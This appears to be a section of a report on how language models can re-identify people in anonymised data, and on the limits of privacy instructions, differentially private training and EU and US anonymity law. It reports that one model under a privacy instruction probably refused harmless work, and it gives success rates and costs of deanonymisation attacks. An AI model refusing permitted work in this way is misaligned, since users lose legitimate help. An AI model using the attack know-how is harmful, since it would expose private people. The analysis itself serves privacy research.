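A company that runs a model can instruct it not to identify people. This protection assumes the attacker uses the company's service and cannot change the instructions. Ko and colleagues tested this approach on their workplace tasks, in which one person appears in both a named table and an anonymous one. They gave the agents a general instruction to protect privacy, then measured how often the agents linked the two records and scored how well they completed the task from 0 to 1.

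| Request and model | Linked before | Linked after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary analysis** | | | | |
| o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| **Find a particular person** | | | | |
| o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 0.99 | 0.45 |

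The instruction works well when the user does not want to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 lost only 0.05 points in ordinary analysis and stopped nearly all unrequested linking. When the user asked for a particular person, its score fell by more than half. Some of that fall may be desirable, because the user was asking for what the instruction forbade. But GPT-5 lost only 0.05 points on the same tasks while linking almost nobody, so Claude 4.5 probably also refused harmless work.

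Wen and Li found the same kind of instruction less reliable with web search. The instruction reduced the average success rate on the 143 interviews from 75 to 22 percent, more than any change to the text did. But the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra at its high setting stopped naming people, while Llama 4 Maverick's success rate rose from 43 to 48 percent.

A model may withhold a name it has already found. In 37 percent of the cases where a model declined to name the interviewee, the name had appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name under the instruction, but it retrieved the name for 62 percent of the interviews, so anyone who could read the search log would have had it. In 58 percent of the cases without a name, the answer still described the person, sometimes in enough detail to find them with an ordinary web search. One answer described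 a research fellow by field, two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship.

The model also has to recognise what the user is doing before it can refuse, and a request to find publications about a certain project looks like routine library work. Attackers who run a model on their own computers can write their own instructions. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's main test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, have downloadable weights, so no company can enforce a privacy instruction on everyone who uses them.

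### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a release, whatever the attacker knows. A developer can apply it to a model by adding noise during training. The guarantee then covers attacks on the training data, such as scoring possible diagnoses for Torwid, recovering a memorised letter or testing whether the developer trained on her e-mails.

The guarantee does not cover text in the prompt. If an attacker pastes in Torwid's forum posts, the model receives them whether or not it was trained on her data. The general knowledge needed to interpret them, such as where drivers make hook turns, comes from so many documents that removing one person's would hardly affect it. For the same reason, private training cannot stop a model from comparing two profiles in a pool or reading a web page about her clinic.

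Differentially private training could weaken attacks that recognise an author from a single text, because these attacks seem to depend on what the model retained from the author's earlier writing. However, the guarantee would have to cover everything the author wrote. A guarantee of *ε* = 0.1 for each post adds up to *ε* = 100 for someone with a thousand posts, which is no protection in practice. Even a guarantee for all of the author's writing would not cover what other people had written about them.

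A hospital can also train a model on its letters with differential privacy and publish artificial letters it generates. Xin and colleagues tried this with GPT-2. The share of information in the patient descriptions that remained available fell from 48 percent without differential privacy to about 10 percent with it, even at the extremely weak setting of *ε* = 1,024. But a second model that used the artificial descriptions answered only 42 percent of the exam questions correctly, compared with 44 percent when it had no description. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a newer model might lose less.

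### When the law considers data anonymous

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators must consider all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the holder of the data or by another person. Which means are reasonably likely depends partly on the cost of identification, the time it takes and the technology available. The law therefore makes an assumption about what attackers can do, which changes as they improve.

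In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts their data from the model, and that a user obtains it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to assess each model individually.

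This standard covers the same people as differentially private training. A model could meet it and still infer Torwid's home town from posts in a prompt, although the GDPR may then apply to whoever pasted them in. Correct answers do not prove that a model fails the standard, since GPT-4o could guess most people's sex from their first names. A regulator needs an imputation baseline to tell such guesses from retained data.

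In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data with codes in place of names are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. It depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people behind the codes. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Board could identify the commenters, so it still had to tell them who would receive their comments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data.

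Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that the Italian data protection authority fined the data company IQVIA €7 million in September 2026 over a database of one million patients. IQVIA had removed the names and argued that the data were anonymous, partly because an assessment based on *k*-anonymity had found a low risk. But each patient had a permanent code that linked their diagnoses, prescriptions and tests from as far back as 2001, and the database also included their birth year, sex and location. The authority replied that *k*-anonymity considers only some of the attributes, so it may still be possible to single out a patient. The database also contained free-text notes in which doctors had typed details that directly identified 3,370 patients.

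IQVIA could not rely on the 2025 ruling because the authority found that the company had designed the whole system and was not merely a recipient. According to Hennis, IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

The authority asked whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link the person's record to other data, or infer something new about them. The third question can't be taken literally, because Dwork and Naor proved that any useful release lets some attacker infer something about somebody. A regulator therefore has to decide which inferences count.

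American health privacy law allows expert determination as an alternative to Safe Harbor's fixed list of deletions. A qualified statistician certifies that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone using the data and other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. The European test also considers people other than the intended recipient, so a file could pass in America and fail in Europe. Neither test sets a numerical limit on the risk.

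Cheaper attacks directly affect both tests, but not Safe Harbor's list, which stays the same when technology improves. Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital not actually know that the remaining data could identify someone. Paleka and colleagues found that an agent could match professional investigators for $16 instead of $284. A regulator who thought it unlikely that anyone would spend $284 investigating an ordinary patient might think differently about $16, even though the file is the same. Some American experts already put an expiry date on their certificates for this reason.

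Because many attempts fail, the cost of a correct identification depends on the success rate as well as the price of each attempt. The search agent that Lermen and colleagues tested cost $1 to $4 per person and correctly named 67 percent of the Hacker News users, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. If it could identify only one person in 100, each correct name would cost $100 to $400, excluding the cost of checking. Identification might therefore still be too expensive to be reasonably likely when text has been carefully rewritten, but perhaps not when only the names have been removed.

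The ruling on coded data becomes less useful to companies for the same reason. Deloitte did not have the key to the codes, but it had comments people had written themselves. If a comment describes a distinctive career or closely resembles its author's published writing, a recipient with a current language model may be able to identify the author without the key.
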